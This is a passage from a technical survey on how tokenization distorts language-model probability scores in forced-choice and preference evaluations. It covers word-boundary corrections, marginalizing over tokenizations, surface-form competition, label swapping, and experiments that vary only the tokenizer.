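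A shorter option absorbs a longer one's probability only when the longer option's tokens begin with the shorter option's tokens. Xu and colleagues found that after "natural language", Llama 3.2 gives "_processing" a probability of 0.788 but "_processin" only 1.35 × 10⁻⁵, even though "_processing" begins with "_processin". The longer word has its own token, so the model doesn't reach it through the shorter string's tokens. In Llama 3.1, "1" doesn't absorb "10", which has its own token, but "100" does absorb "1000", which doesn't. Always subtracting the longer number's probability from the shorter one's would therefore be wrong for some models.

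### Corrections for the end of a word

Words overlap in the same way. Most current tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word's first token, so the end of the word is unmarked until the next token. Oh and Schuler (2024) prove in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* that word probabilities computed by the chain rule alone can therefore add up to more than one. Their proof uses a model that gives a probability of 1 to a token that begins a word, and then 1 to a token that continues it. The word made of the first token alone and the word made of both tokens each get a probability of 1, so the sum is 2.

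Their example compares "I was a mat in France" with "I was a matron in France". GPT-2's tokenizer splits "matron" into "_mat" and "ron", so under the chain rule "matron" can never be more likely than "mat", even though it makes more sense in this sentence. The implausibility of "mat" instead lowers the probability of the next word, because "_in" is much less likely than "ron" after "_mat".

Oh and Schuler correct this by counting the space after a word as part of it, and the space before it as part of the previous word. For a word w after the context c, the formula is

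P(w | c) = P(tokens of w | c) × P(B | c, w) / P(B | c)

Here B is the set of tokens that begin a new word, and P(B | …) is their total probability at the next position. The numerator includes the probability that the word ends where it should, and the denominator divides out the probability of the space before it. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derived the same correction at about the same time and also included the end-of-sequence marker in B. They show that tokenizers that mark the ends of words consistently, as the original BPE procedure did, don't need the correction.

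Suppose that the model assigns "_mat" a probability of 0.010 after "I was a", and "ron" a probability of 0.90 after "_mat". The chain rule then gives 0.010 for "mat" and 0.009 for "matron". Suppose also that the probability that a new word starts next is 0.05 after "mat", 0.98 after "matron" and 0.99 after "I was a". The corrected probabilities are 0.010 × 0.05 / 0.99 = 0.0005 for "mat" and 0.009 × 0.98 / 0.99 = 0.0089 for "matron". After the correction, "matron" is about 18 times as likely as "mat".

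In a forced choice, the denominator is the same for every option and cancels, so only the probability that the word ends there affects the result. The evaluator still has to decide which tokens count as an ending. Pimentel and Meister point out that a full stop may or may not mark the end of a word, depending on the researcher's definition. A model answering a forced choice will often follow "yes" with a full stop, a comma, a line break or the end of its reply. If the evaluator accepts only tokens that start with a space, the correction penalises "yes" for being followed by punctuation.

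Both papers applied the correction to studies that use word probabilities to predict how long people take to read. Pimentel and Meister found statistically significant differences in the estimates, but the earlier studies' conclusions held. Oh and Schuler found that the corrected probabilities predicted reading times slightly less well and gave smaller estimates of the delay caused by one type of misleading sentence. These results are averages over ordinary text, where few words are the beginning of a much more likely word. For two options such as "mat" and "matron", the correction can change which one has the higher probability.

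### Summing over every way to split a string

The model can also spell one string with different sequences of tokens. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary with the tokens a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. The string "cab" can then be a single token, "c" and "ab", "ca" and "b", or three separate letters. The tokenizer always chooses the same split, but the model gives the others some probability too, because the softmax function never assigns exactly zero. The full probability of a string s is the sum over all sequences t that spell it:

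P(s) = Σ P(t), over all t with decode(t) = s

If we count only each string's default split, the probabilities of all possible strings can add up to less than one, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes. One of the paper's remedies is to divide each string's probability by the total probability of all default splits. This doesn't affect comparisons between complete strings, since the divisor is the same for each.

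The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, so researchers estimate the sum from a sample. They draw splits from a distribution Q, divide the model's probability for each split by its probability under Q, and average the results. Cao and Rimell (2021) did this in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, with 128 splits per document and English and German models they had trained on news. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Including the other splits reduced perplexity by up to 1.9% on abstracts of English scientific papers and 0.9% on German web pages, but by very little on news.

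Cao and Rimell could sample splits from only one kind of tokenizer. Chirkova and colleagues developed a method that works with any tokenizer and tested it on GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM. Counting the non-default splits usually changed the log-likelihood by less than 0.5%, with a maximum of about 2% on transcribed speech. For 90% of individual words from Wikipedia, the sampling method, which uses GPT-2's own probabilities, gave the default split a probability above 0.999. For 0.7%, including "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic", that probability was below 0.5. An evaluator who scores common words such as "yes" and "no" can therefore ignore the other splits, but one who scores the names of drugs or species should check them.

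Vieira and colleagues found a larger difference. Their method reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average prediction loss on a text from 0.66 to 0.53 bits per byte. They think this is partly because the most likely split of the text was often not the default. However, they used only the first 4,000 bytes of one test set, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.59 to 0.74 and 0.49 to 0.57). Researchers therefore don't yet know how much probability long options lose when an evaluator counts only the default split. The two studies' results agree for a short, common string. "Hello, world" has 78 possible splits in GPT-2, and nearly all the probability falls on the default.

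Non-default splits may also contain useful information. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) cites earlier work in which summing over them gave better answers to questions than ordinary decoding.

### Converting a model from tokens to bytes

A more general solution is to compute the probability of text directly, one character or byte at a time. Vieira and colleagues do this by finding every sequence of tokens that covers a given string, meaning that it spells the string and only its last token may run past the end. The probability that a text starts with the string is the sum over this covering. For "Hello, worl", the covering contains 36,608 sequences, but the one that ends in "_world" holds 98% of the probability. The probability of an option after a prompt is then

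P(o | c) = P(text starts with c + o) / P(text starts with c)

Both terms refer to text, so it makes no difference whether a space belongs to the prompt or to the option. Computing the full covering is impractical for long strings, so Vieira and colleagues keep only the K most likely groups of sequences at each step. They find that accuracy improves little once K reaches 8.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, need much less computation because they keep only sequences that the tokenizer could have produced. Their method, ByteSampler, tests a sequence by checking only its pairs of neighbouring tokens. The remaining sequences share all their tokens except a few near the end of the string. Handling a prompt's ending this way takes an average of 0.72 extra tokens of computation, compared with about 2 × 10³⁰ for the full covering.

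Hayase and colleagues tested ByteSampler on OLMo 2 1B with English texts cut off at an arbitrary character. Predicting the next character from the ordinary tokenization of the cut text gave a loss of 6.94 bits per character. ByteSampler reduced the loss to 0.87, close to the 0.85 the model achieves when it predicts whole tokens. ByteSampler predicted the next character correctly 82% of the time, compared with 72% for token healing and 29% with no correction.

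The method of Vieira and colleagues includes the probability that the model gives to splits the tokenizer would never produce. ByteSampler solves the prompt boundary problem but leaves this probability out. The omission makes little difference for common answer words.

Byte-level probabilities also put models with different tokenizers on the same scale, which helps in comparing their preferences. But they make overlap between options more common. The byte-level probability of "1" always includes the probability of "10", whatever the tokenizer, so the evaluator still has to score the end of the answer.

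All of these methods recover the probability of one exact string. After "Answer:", they can add the probability of the token "_A" to that of a space token followed by "A", because both produce the text "Answer: A". They don't include the token "A" without a space, which produces "Answer:A". They also don't combine "yes", "Yes" and "yeah", which a reader would take as the same answer. Similarly, "SUPPORTED" and "SUPPORTS" express the same verdict, but the probability of the string "SUPPORTS" doesn't include replies of "SUPPORTED". The evaluator has to decide which strings express the same answer, compute the probability of each, and add the results.

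## When split probability can reverse the preferred option

Because of surface-form competition, a model can favour an option overall but give its scored string less probability than the rival option's string. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term.

Their main example is a question about what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle, and only the whirlpool bath makes sense. The prompt contains the question without the options, so the model gives much of its probability to "bathtub" and "a bathtub", which are good answers but aren't among the options. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", a rare phrase that can then score below "puddle".

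Rewording one option can change the model's choice. When asked which North American nation has the most people, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada". Two answers with nearly the same meaning can also score very differently. As explanations for why a bar closed, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so the first was roughly 55 times as probable.

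Holtzman and colleagues conclude that comparing raw string probabilities favours answers with fewer paraphrases. They used questions with right answers, and their PMI correction raised accuracy on most of them. Preference questions have no answer key, so a reversal there can go unnoticed.

### Total probabilities and scored shares

Let T_X be the total probability of option X over all its surface forms, and s_X its scored share, the fraction of T_X that falls on the form the evaluator reads. The evaluator then sees a probability of T_X × s_X. Dividing by the same product for option Y gives the observed odds:

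observed odds = (T_X / T_Y) × (s_X / s_Y)

The ratio T_X / T_Y is the model's real preference, meaning how often it would give each answer in any wording. The ratio s_X / s_Y is the error. The logarithms of the two ratios add, so the error shifts the log-odds by ln(s_X / s_Y).

If both options lose the same fraction of their probability, the error ratio is 1 and the loss cancels, however large it is. An evaluator who reads only a tenth of each answer's probability still gets the right odds. If Y loses a larger fraction than X, the evaluator overstates a real preference for X but makes the right choice. A real preference for X reverses only when X loses more than Y and the imbalance is larger than the preference:

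s_Y / s_X > T_X / T_Y

Suppose two models have the same disposition but different tokenizers. Each gives a total probability of 0.55 to X, 0.40 to Y, and 0.05 to refusals and other text. With tokenizer 1, nearly all of each answer's probability is on the form that the evaluator scores. With tokenizer 2, the model writes half of its X answers in a form that the evaluator leaves out, such as the word without its leading space.

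| | Tokenizer 1 | Tokenizer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scored share of X | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Scored share of Y | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Probability read for X | 0.5225 | 0.275 |
| Probability read for Y | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Observed odds of X to Y | 1.375 | 0.764 |
| Renormalised preference for X | 58% | 43% |

The evaluator concludes that one model prefers X and the other prefers Y. The real odds of X over Y are 0.55 / 0.40 = 1.375. Under tokenizer 2, the choice reverses because the ratio of Y's share to X's share is larger than this, at 0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8. With Y's share at 0.90, any share for X below about 0.65 reverses the choice.

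The option mass is 0.90 under tokenizer 1 and 0.64 under tokenizer 2, but a low option mass doesn't prove that the preferred option has reversed. If both shares were 0.67, the option mass would still be 0.64, and the evaluator would correctly choose X.

### A guarantee that needs no list of synonyms

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a condition under which the unread forms can't matter. For each option ℓ after a prompt x, they define a set G_ℓ of all the strings that express it, including ℓ itself. The amount of surface-form competition is the probability of these sets that the evaluator doesn't read:

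SFC = Σ_ℓ [P(G_ℓ | x) − P(ℓ | x)]

Under tokenizer 2 this is 0.275 for X plus 0.04 for Y, or 0.315. An evaluator who knew every member of each set could choose the option whose set has the highest total. But Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that evaluators rarely know the full sets, because a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens and many are partial synonyms of an option.

They therefore use a bound. Surface-form competition can't exceed the probability that falls outside the scored strings, which is one minus the option mass. In the worst case, all of that probability belongs to the runner-up. If adding it would still leave the runner-up behind, unread forms can't have changed the choice:

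1 − option mass < P(top option) − P(runner-up)

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. The remaining 0.10 could raise "puddle" to 0.45 at most, so "whirlpool bath" remains the preferred option.

With only two options, the runner-up's probability cancels from both sides, and the condition reduces to the top option's scored string holding more than half of all the probability. Tokenizer 1 meets this condition, since X has 0.5225. In the original form, the gap between the options is 0.1425 and the probability outside them is 0.0975. Tokenizer 2 does not meet it, because the apparent winner, Y, has only 0.36. The gap is 0.085, and the 0.365 outside the options is more than enough to close it.

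Failing the test doesn't prove that the choice is wrong. If both shares are 0.67, X has 0.37 and Y has 0.27, so X is the right answer even though the test fails. The outside probability may belong to the leading option or to neither, so when the test fails, the evaluator has to find out where that probability went.

The guarantee also has assumptions that an evaluator can break without noticing.

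- No option may be the beginning of another, or the option mass could exceed one. Wiegreffe and colleagues found such options in 24 of 1,140 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and in 5 of 500 from CommonsenseQA. Many of the MMLU cases were numbers such as 2 and 200.
- No string may express two options. In the bath question, both "cup" and "coffee cup" are options, and a reply of "a mug" could count towards either.
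- The probabilities must belong to complete options, not just to their first tokens.
- The evaluator must apply the test before renormalising, which leaves nothing outside the options and lets any choice that isn't an exact tie pass.

How often a reading passes depends mostly on the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried three formats on six models, and the table shows the percentage of MMLU questions that passed for four of the models. Each cell gives the percentage for a prompt with no solved example, then, after the slash, for a prompt with one.

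| Model | Question only, answer text scored | Options listed, answer text scored | Options listed under letters, letters scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 0.2 / 0.9 | 6.2 / 37.5 | 3.7 / 78.3 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 0.5 / 2.8 | 2.9 / 51.9 | 1.1 / 88.2 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 0.8 / 1.1 | 86.0 / 88.9 | 98.9 / 98.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.9 / 3.8 | 91.8 / 94.6 | 99.9 / 100.0 |

Answer-text scoring without a list of options almost never passed, even on the strongest model. Letters passed nearly every time on the two models in the table trained to follow instructions (Flan-T5 and text-davinci-003), although accuracy didn't always rise with the option mass. The size of the gap also matters. With letters and no example, GPT-3 davinci's option mass averaged 68%, but only 1.1% of questions passed because the leading letter was seldom far enough ahead.

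These models are old, but some newer ones also leave a lot of probability outside the options. Buchanan and Foster measured an average option mass of 0.758 for Llama 3.1 70B. At that average, the leading label needs more than 66% of the renormalised probability to pass. The threshold is 55% for Llama 3.1 8B and barely above 50% for Qwen 3. They had already added up the forms of each letter, so the missing probability must be on other tokens. They mention that models trained to write in markdown may put an emphasis mark such as an asterisk before the label. That mark could come before either answer, so the evaluator has to read the next token to assign its probability.

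The guarantee only rules out a reversal caused by answer forms whose probability was not read. Qwen 3 14B's lopsided answers to identical portfolios easily meet the guarantee's condition, although they reflect the option's letter rather than the portfolio.

### What swapping the labels corrects

When an evaluator swaps the labels, as Buchanan and Foster did, X stands under A the first time and under B the second. Let v be the real preference, ln(T_X / T_Y), and let b be the error tied to the letters, ln(s_A / s_B). The observed log-odds of X over Y are then

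X under A: v + b
X under B: v − b

The average of the log-odds from the two orders is v, so the error cancels whatever its size. Suppose the letter A has a scored share of 0.50 and B has 0.90, with the same totals as before. When X is under A, the evaluator reads 0.275 for X and 0.36 for Y, so the log-odds are −0.27. When X is under B, the evaluator reads 0.495 for X and 0.20 for Y, so the log-odds are 0.91. The average is 0.32, the logarithm of the real odds, 1.375.

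This works only for log-odds. If an evaluator instead counts the choice in each order, they record one win for Y and one for X, and conclude that the model is indifferent. The same happens whenever the real preference is weaker than the error.

Averaging the renormalised probabilities falls between these two methods. It gives X 57.3% in the example, close to the true 57.9%, but the shortfall grows quickly with the error. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives its size for models that judge which of two responses is better. Averaging over the two orders multiplies the judge's apparent sensitivity to small differences in quality by about 1 − D², where D is the probability of choosing the response shown first minus that of choosing the other when both are equally good. A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so it appears to have only about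 36% of its real sensitivity. On held-out data, *OSCAR* found that averaging left Llama-4-Scout with 54% of the sensitivity estimated after allowing for position. The paper studies position bias, but the algebra is the same for anything that adds a constant to the log-odds, including unequal scored shares. Both *OSCAR* and *DIAL* (2026) avoid the shortfall by estimating the order effect as a separate term for each judge.

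It is therefore hard to tell indifference from a strong bias towards one label. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) usually asked each question ten times in each order and pooled the answers. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it always answered A, whichever option was labelled A. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always picking A is a way for models to express indifference when they have to choose. Their evidence is that a utility model predicts other choices much better after averaging over both orders.

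However, a constant bias towards A would produce the same improvement, because averaging removes its direction. The result at $3,000 shows only that GPT-4o's preference was weak compared with its bias towards the letter. Suppose the bias is 5 in log-odds and the model favours the car by 1, or odds of 2.7 to 1. It then answers A 99.8% of the time when the car is under A and 98.2% of the time when the money is. It has about an 81% chance of answering A in all twenty replies, which the evaluator would record as an exact tie. A bias of this size is realistic, since GPT-4o scored 0.009 in Buchanan and Foster's test with identical portfolios, on an index where 1 means an even split. That score corresponds to a log-odds gap of roughly 5.

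Mazeika and colleagues counted written replies, so probability on unmeasured tokens doesn't explain their result. But in a study that measures only one token per label, the same pattern would appear if that token held a larger share of the probability for some labels than for others.

The cancellation also requires b to be the same in both orders. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) state this assumption explicitly in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They treat the observed probability of a label as proportional to the label's prior times the model's belief in the option beside it, and assume that neither depends on the order of the options. Averaging the log probabilities over n runs, ordered so that each of the n options appears once under every label, then separates the prior from the belief. Their evidence suggests that the assumption is roughly right within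 one prompt format. Across 20 models, each model's label bias was moderately similar from one subject to another, but adding solved examples to the prompt could change which label a model favoured.

The assumption fails if the share depends on the option's wording. For example, a model might reply with the letter when an option is a long description but write out the option itself when it is a single word. The short option then has the lower share whether it is labeled A or B, so averaging the two orders doesn't reduce the error. Averaging also doesn't fully correct for the article "A", because the article adds to one label's probability instead of multiplying it.

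In answer-text scoring, the shares belong to the answer words, so reordering the options can't cancel the difference. If X has a share of 0.50 and Y has 0.90 in both orders, the evaluator wrongly chooses Y both times, so agreement between the two orders is no evidence against this error.

With "yes" and "no", the evaluator can reverse the question, asking first whether the model prefers the long task and then whether it prefers the short one. The words then act as labels, and an error tied to them cancels in the same way. This only works if the model treats the two questions as opposites and the shares stay the same. The evaluator can't swap options like "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" this way, because each name can only refer to its own option.

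### Why close choices are the most exposed

The stronger the real preference for X, the more unequal the shares have to be to reverse it. The table gives the point at which X loses.

| Real preference, X to Y | X loses if its scored share is below |
|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 96% of Y's share |
| 55 to 45 | 82% of Y's share |
| 60 to 40 | 67% of Y's share |
| 75 to 25 | 33% of Y's share |
| 90 to 10 | 11% of Y's share |
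| 99 to 1 | 1% of Y's share |

When two options are nearly even, the preferred one can change if the measurement counts a few percentage points more of one option's probability than of the other's. A preference of 99 to 1 almost always holds unless the measurement misses the main form of the preferred answer.

Similarly, studies of option order find that order matters more when the model's preference is weak. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), shuffling the options changed over a third of answers when the model's top probability was below 0.8, but only 7% when it was at least 0.999. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) attributes order effects to a positional bias that acts when the model is uncertain between its top choices.

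Close choices are common in preference studies, partly because researchers seek them out. A capable model strongly favours the right answer to most benchmark questions, but a preference question has no right answer, and a one-sided choice gives little information about a trade-off. When Buchanan and Foster estimated risk aversion, they left out pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. To measure how much extra return compensates a model for extra risk, researchers have to look for the point where it is indifferent.

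Unequal shares move the indifference point, especially for models whose log-odds respond weakly to the options. Buchanan and Foster estimated this response as κ, the change in log-odds per unit of utility, where a unit is worth roughly one percentage point of expected return. κ was 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B but 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. The shares of 0.50 and 0.90 shift the log-odds by 0.59. If the evaluator didn't correct for this, Gemma's indifference point would move by 0.4 units and Llama's by 15, although the expected returns on offer ranged only from 2% to 18%. Buchanan and Foster swapped the labels, which protects their estimates from an error tied to the letters.

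### How unequal shares imitate a difference between models

Differential item functioning follows from the formula for the observed odds. On the log-odds scale, a difference in shares between two models looks as if the question were harder for one model to agree with than for the other.

For comparison, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested benchmark questions for differential item functioning between English and other languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, 48.3% of the questions showed a significant difference, and the average shift in difficulty was 1.14 on the log-odds scale. The shift of 0.59 in the worked example is about half as large, although the study compared languages, not tokenizers.

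Standard tests for faulty questions would detect a token-reading error only if it varied between questions. These tests usually align the two groups using anchor questions that are supposed to work the same way for both. If a model writes half of its "yes" answers in a form that the scoring misses, and does so on every question, the anchors shift with the other questions. The test then finds no faulty questions and attributes the whole difference to the trait. Wording half of the questions so that "no" expresses the trait reveals the error, because the error then pushes the trait scores from the two halves in opposite directions.

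Some comparisons remain valid even with a constant error. Sühr and colleagues describe a weaker condition, metric invariance, in which two groups' answers respond equally strongly to the trait but may start from different levels. A constant share error changes only the level of the log-odds, so an evaluator can still use them to compare how strongly two models respond to an extra percentage point of return, but can't conclude from the level alone that one is more willing to take risks.

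## Experiments that change the tokenizer and keep the training the same

Llama and Qwen models differ in training text, size and architecture as well as in their tokenizers, so comparing their answers can't show how much of a difference comes from the tokenizer. To measure that effect, researchers have to train models that differ only in their tokenizers, or find a substitute for a second model.

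### One word inside or outside the vocabulary

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more probability a model gives a string because the string has its own token. Suppose one vocabulary contains "hello" and another doesn't, so the second tokenizer splits the word into "he" and "llo". Two models trained on the same text with these tokenizers may give "hello" different probabilities, and the difference is the effect of the token.

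A trained model has only one tokenizer, so researchers can observe only one of these two probabilities. Comparing words that have a token with words that don't would be misleading, because tokenizers give tokens to frequent strings, which a model would predict better anyway. Lesci and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which economists often use when a fixed threshold decides who receives a treatment. For example, if students above a set mark get a scholarship, those just above and just below it are nearly alike, so a sudden jump in later results at that mark is probably due to the scholarship.

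BPE has such a threshold. It adds tokens one at a time and stops when the vocabulary reaches a size that the developer chose in advance. The last string to get a token and the first to miss out are about equally common. Lesci and colleagues ran the procedure far past the cutoff to see which strings would have come next. For the strings in a window of 5,000 around the cutoff, they recorded the average log-probability wherever each string occurred in held-out text. They then fitted

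average log-probability = f(rank) + ψ × W

Here rank is the string's place in the order of merges, f is a straight line, and W is 1 if the string has a token and 0 if it doesn't. The jump at the cutoff, ψ, is the estimated effect of having a token. The estimate was unstable when the window held fewer than 500 strings, but became stable with at least 1,000 on each side of the cutoff.

They also proved what ψ should be in two extreme cases. A perfect model, which reproduces the distribution of the text exactly, has a ψ of zero. If "hello" follows some context 1% of the time, a perfect model gives it a probability of 0.01 when it is a single token. With the tokenizer that splits it, the model might give "he" 0.02 and then "llo" 0.5, which multiply to the same 0.01. An untrained model that gives all V tokens the same probability assigns 1/V to a one-token string and about 1/V² to a two-token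 string, so its ψ is at least roughly ln V, which is 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000.

Trained models fell between these extremes. In a model with 57 million parameters (not counting embeddings), strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, and strings just outside had −10.60. The difference of 2.88 nats (units of natural log-probability) means that having its own token made a string roughly 17 times as probable. At 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7.

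More training did not bring the models closer to the perfect case. In the small model, the effect dropped sharply over the first 2,000 steps, then slowly grew until training ended at step 50,000. The effect was smaller in larger models, but differed little between 340 million and 850 million parameters. Even in the largest models, it did not seem to shrink with more training. These models are tiny by current standards and were trained only on English, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown.

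An effect of this size could easily reverse a forced choice between answer texts. Suppose a model would give X a 60% share and Y 40% if both were single tokens, but its tokenizer splits X in two. If the split lowers X's log-probability by 1 nat, X's share falls to 36%, and if it lowers it by 2.88 nats, the share falls to 8%. If the tokenizer splits both options in two, the losses roughly cancel.

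However, the estimate applies to strings near the vocabulary cutoff, which are much rarer than "yes" and "no". The effect was weaker with a vocabulary of 8,000, where strings at the cutoff are more common. Lesci and colleagues suggest that models learn frequent strings better even when they are split. They also argue that the effect may extend well beyond the window, because log-probability hardly changed with rank. The effect is probably larger for a rare option such as "whirlpool bath" than for a common one, but the experiment didn't test this directly.

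This effect differs from surface-form competition, in which the lost probability goes to other wordings of the same answer. Here it might go to a synonym or to a different answer, and Lesci and colleagues didn't measure which. Evaluators should leave the effect in when they want to predict a model's exact wording, but it distorts comparisons of two models' dispositions.

### Whole models with different tokenizers

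Such changes in probability may also alter what models choose. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models, each with a different existing tokenizer, including those of GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2. The models have the same architecture, with about a billion parameters outside the embeddings, and learned from the same mixture of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. They also share a starting point. The researchers combined the vocabularies into one list and gave each token the same initial embedding in every model that has it.

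Meister's TokEval experiments cover 46 tokenizer configurations, 44 of them custom-made, in models with 1.27 billion parameters. The custom tokenizers all have about 128,000 tokens but differ in the algorithm that selects the tokens, the rule that cuts text into chunks, and the text they were trained on.

Different tokenizers turn the same text into different numbers of tokens, so researchers who change the tokenizer can keep either the training text or the number of training tokens the same, but not both.

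| | TokSuite | TokEval |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every tokenizer | Architecture, initial values, data mixture, number of training tokens | Architecture, training documents and their order |
| Differs between tokenizers | Amount of text seen (100 GB with the byte-level ByT5 tokenizer, 471 GB with Gemma 2's) | Number of training tokens (9.0 to 10.5 billion) |
| Total parameters | 1.3 to 2.3 billion | 0.98 to 1.60 billion in the released models |

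The total number of parameters varies because a larger vocabulary needs more embeddings.

Altıntaş and colleagues tested whether small changes to a question make a model answer it wrongly. They began with simple items such as "The capital of France is", which most of the models completed correctly. Native speakers then altered the items with typing errors, missing accents, unusual characters and other variations that people produce in practice. The researchers scored the answer texts. Accuracy fell by an average of 24% of its original value across the 14 models, and by between 22% and 27% for 13 of them.

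The exception was the model with the TokenMonster tokenizer, whose accuracy fell by only 17%. TokenMonster has just 32,000 tokens, chosen from English text alone. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a leading space, but TokenMonster uses the same token for both, so its model doesn't have to learn that they are the same word. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency made the model more robust. They can't be sure, because existing tokenizers differ in many ways, and the model was less accurate than others on the unaltered questions.

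Altıntaş and colleagues also trained models of three sizes with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. The drop in accuracy on altered questions was 26% at 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 22% at 7 billion. They conclude that tokenizer design affects robustness more than size does. In the average results, this conclusion depends heavily on TokenMonster, since the other 13 tokenizers differ by about as much as the 1-billion and 7-billion models do. Some individual categories of alteration support it better. Decorative Unicode characters reduced accuracy by more than half with every tokenizer except XGLM's, which converts them to ordinary characters first. With that tokenizer, accuracy fell by only 11%. The amount of training text doesn't seem to explain the differences in robustness, which remained when the researchers retrained four models on equal amounts of text, although accuracy on the unaltered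 questions changed.

In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) tested the TokSuite models on a much wider range of benchmarks. Averaged over the five languages, the gap between the best and worst models was 4.5 percentage points. The gap was far larger on some individual benchmarks, reaching 46 points on ANALOGICAL (36% to 82%). In an older set of 45 English models that also differ only in their tokenizers, average scores differed by up to 5.0 points, and scores on a single benchmark differed by up to 28 points.

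Vocabulary size might explain part of these gaps because it changes the number of parameters, but the models using the XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma tokenizers are spread across the ranking even though all three tokenizers have about 256,000 tokens. Lopardo and colleagues tried 27 existing measures of tokenizers and a new one, and none reliably predicted performance across languages, tasks and sets of models. An evaluator therefore can't reliably predict from two tokenizers which model will score higher, or by how much.

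Meister's results include scores on BLiMP, a benchmark that forces a choice between two strings. Each item pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Models with tokenizers built by the UnigramLM algorithm, which starts from a large vocabulary and removes tokens, scored between 82.4% and 84.1%, among the highest results. A BPE design in the middle of the ranking scored between 81.3% and 81.6%, so these scores differ by at most about three points.

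The tokenizer affected the probability of ordinary text more predictably. Rényi efficiency, a measure of how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary, had a correlation of −0.80 with the bits per byte that a model needed to encode text in its training languages. Its correlation with BLiMP accuracy was −0.32, which was not statistically significant.

Some of these differences in accuracy are also due to chance. Meister trained several configurations twice, so Schaeffer and Koyejo could compare the spread across tokenizers with the spread across repeated runs. The standard deviation across tokenizers was 2.4 times the standard deviation across runs on BLiMP, but 1.2 to 1.6 times on three tests of mathematics and programming. If run-to-run variation is independent of the tokenizer, it accounts for about 17% of the variance across tokenizers on BLiMP and 39% to 69% on the other tests. Most TokSuite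 tokenizers have only one trained model, so the largest gaps on single benchmarks are probably also partly due to chance.

### Why probability can change more than choices

Schaeffer and Koyejo's three-part split of an answer's probability helps to explain why a tokenizer can have a large effect on a string and a small one on accuracy. Let x be the prompt, c the correct option and y the exact string that the evaluator scores for it. Let F be the event that the model replies with one of the options at all. By the chain rule,

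P(y | x) = P(F | x) × P(c | F, x) × P(y | c, F, x)

The code length of the answer is −log₂ P(y | x), the number of bits needed to encode it. Taking −log₂ of both sides turns the product into a sum:

code length = format term + decision term + rendering term

Suppose a model replies with one of the options half the time, picks the correct option in 80% of those replies, and writes that option as the scored string half the time it picks it. The string's probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20, and its code length is 1 + 0.32 + 1 = 2.32 bits. Suppose a different tokenizer makes the model reply with an option only a quarter of the time and changes nothing else. The string's probability falls to 0.10 and its code length rises to 3.32 bits, but the model still picks the correct option in 80% of the replies that give an option, so a forced choice would give the same result with both tokenizers.

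Schaeffer and Koyejo then measured which term changes more when the tokenizer changes. They used 49 trained models, 16 from TokSuite and 33 from TokEval. They tested them on MMLU, ARC-Easy (school science questions), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible ending to a passage). They scored each benchmark once on the option letters and once on the answer texts, which made 16 conditions across the two sets of models.

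As in the silicon example, each option had only one scored string, so the rendering term was zero. If a tokenizer moves some of one option's probability to an unscored form without affecting the other options, the measured decision term also changes. The test therefore does not separate real changes of choice from differences in how much of each option's probability is scored.

For each condition, they plotted the decision term against the total code length per byte, with one point per tokenizer, and calculated the slope. A slope of 0.33 means that a tokenizer that adds one bit to the total tends to add 0.33 bits to the decision term and 0.67 to the format term. If the slope is below 0.5, the format term accounts for more of the difference.

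| Benchmark | Letters, TokSuite | Letters, TokEval | Answer texts, TokSuite | Answer texts, TokEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| HellaSwag | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| GPQA | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The slope was below 0.5 in all 16 conditions, so most of the tokenizer's effect on code length was in the format term, which does not affect a forced choice.

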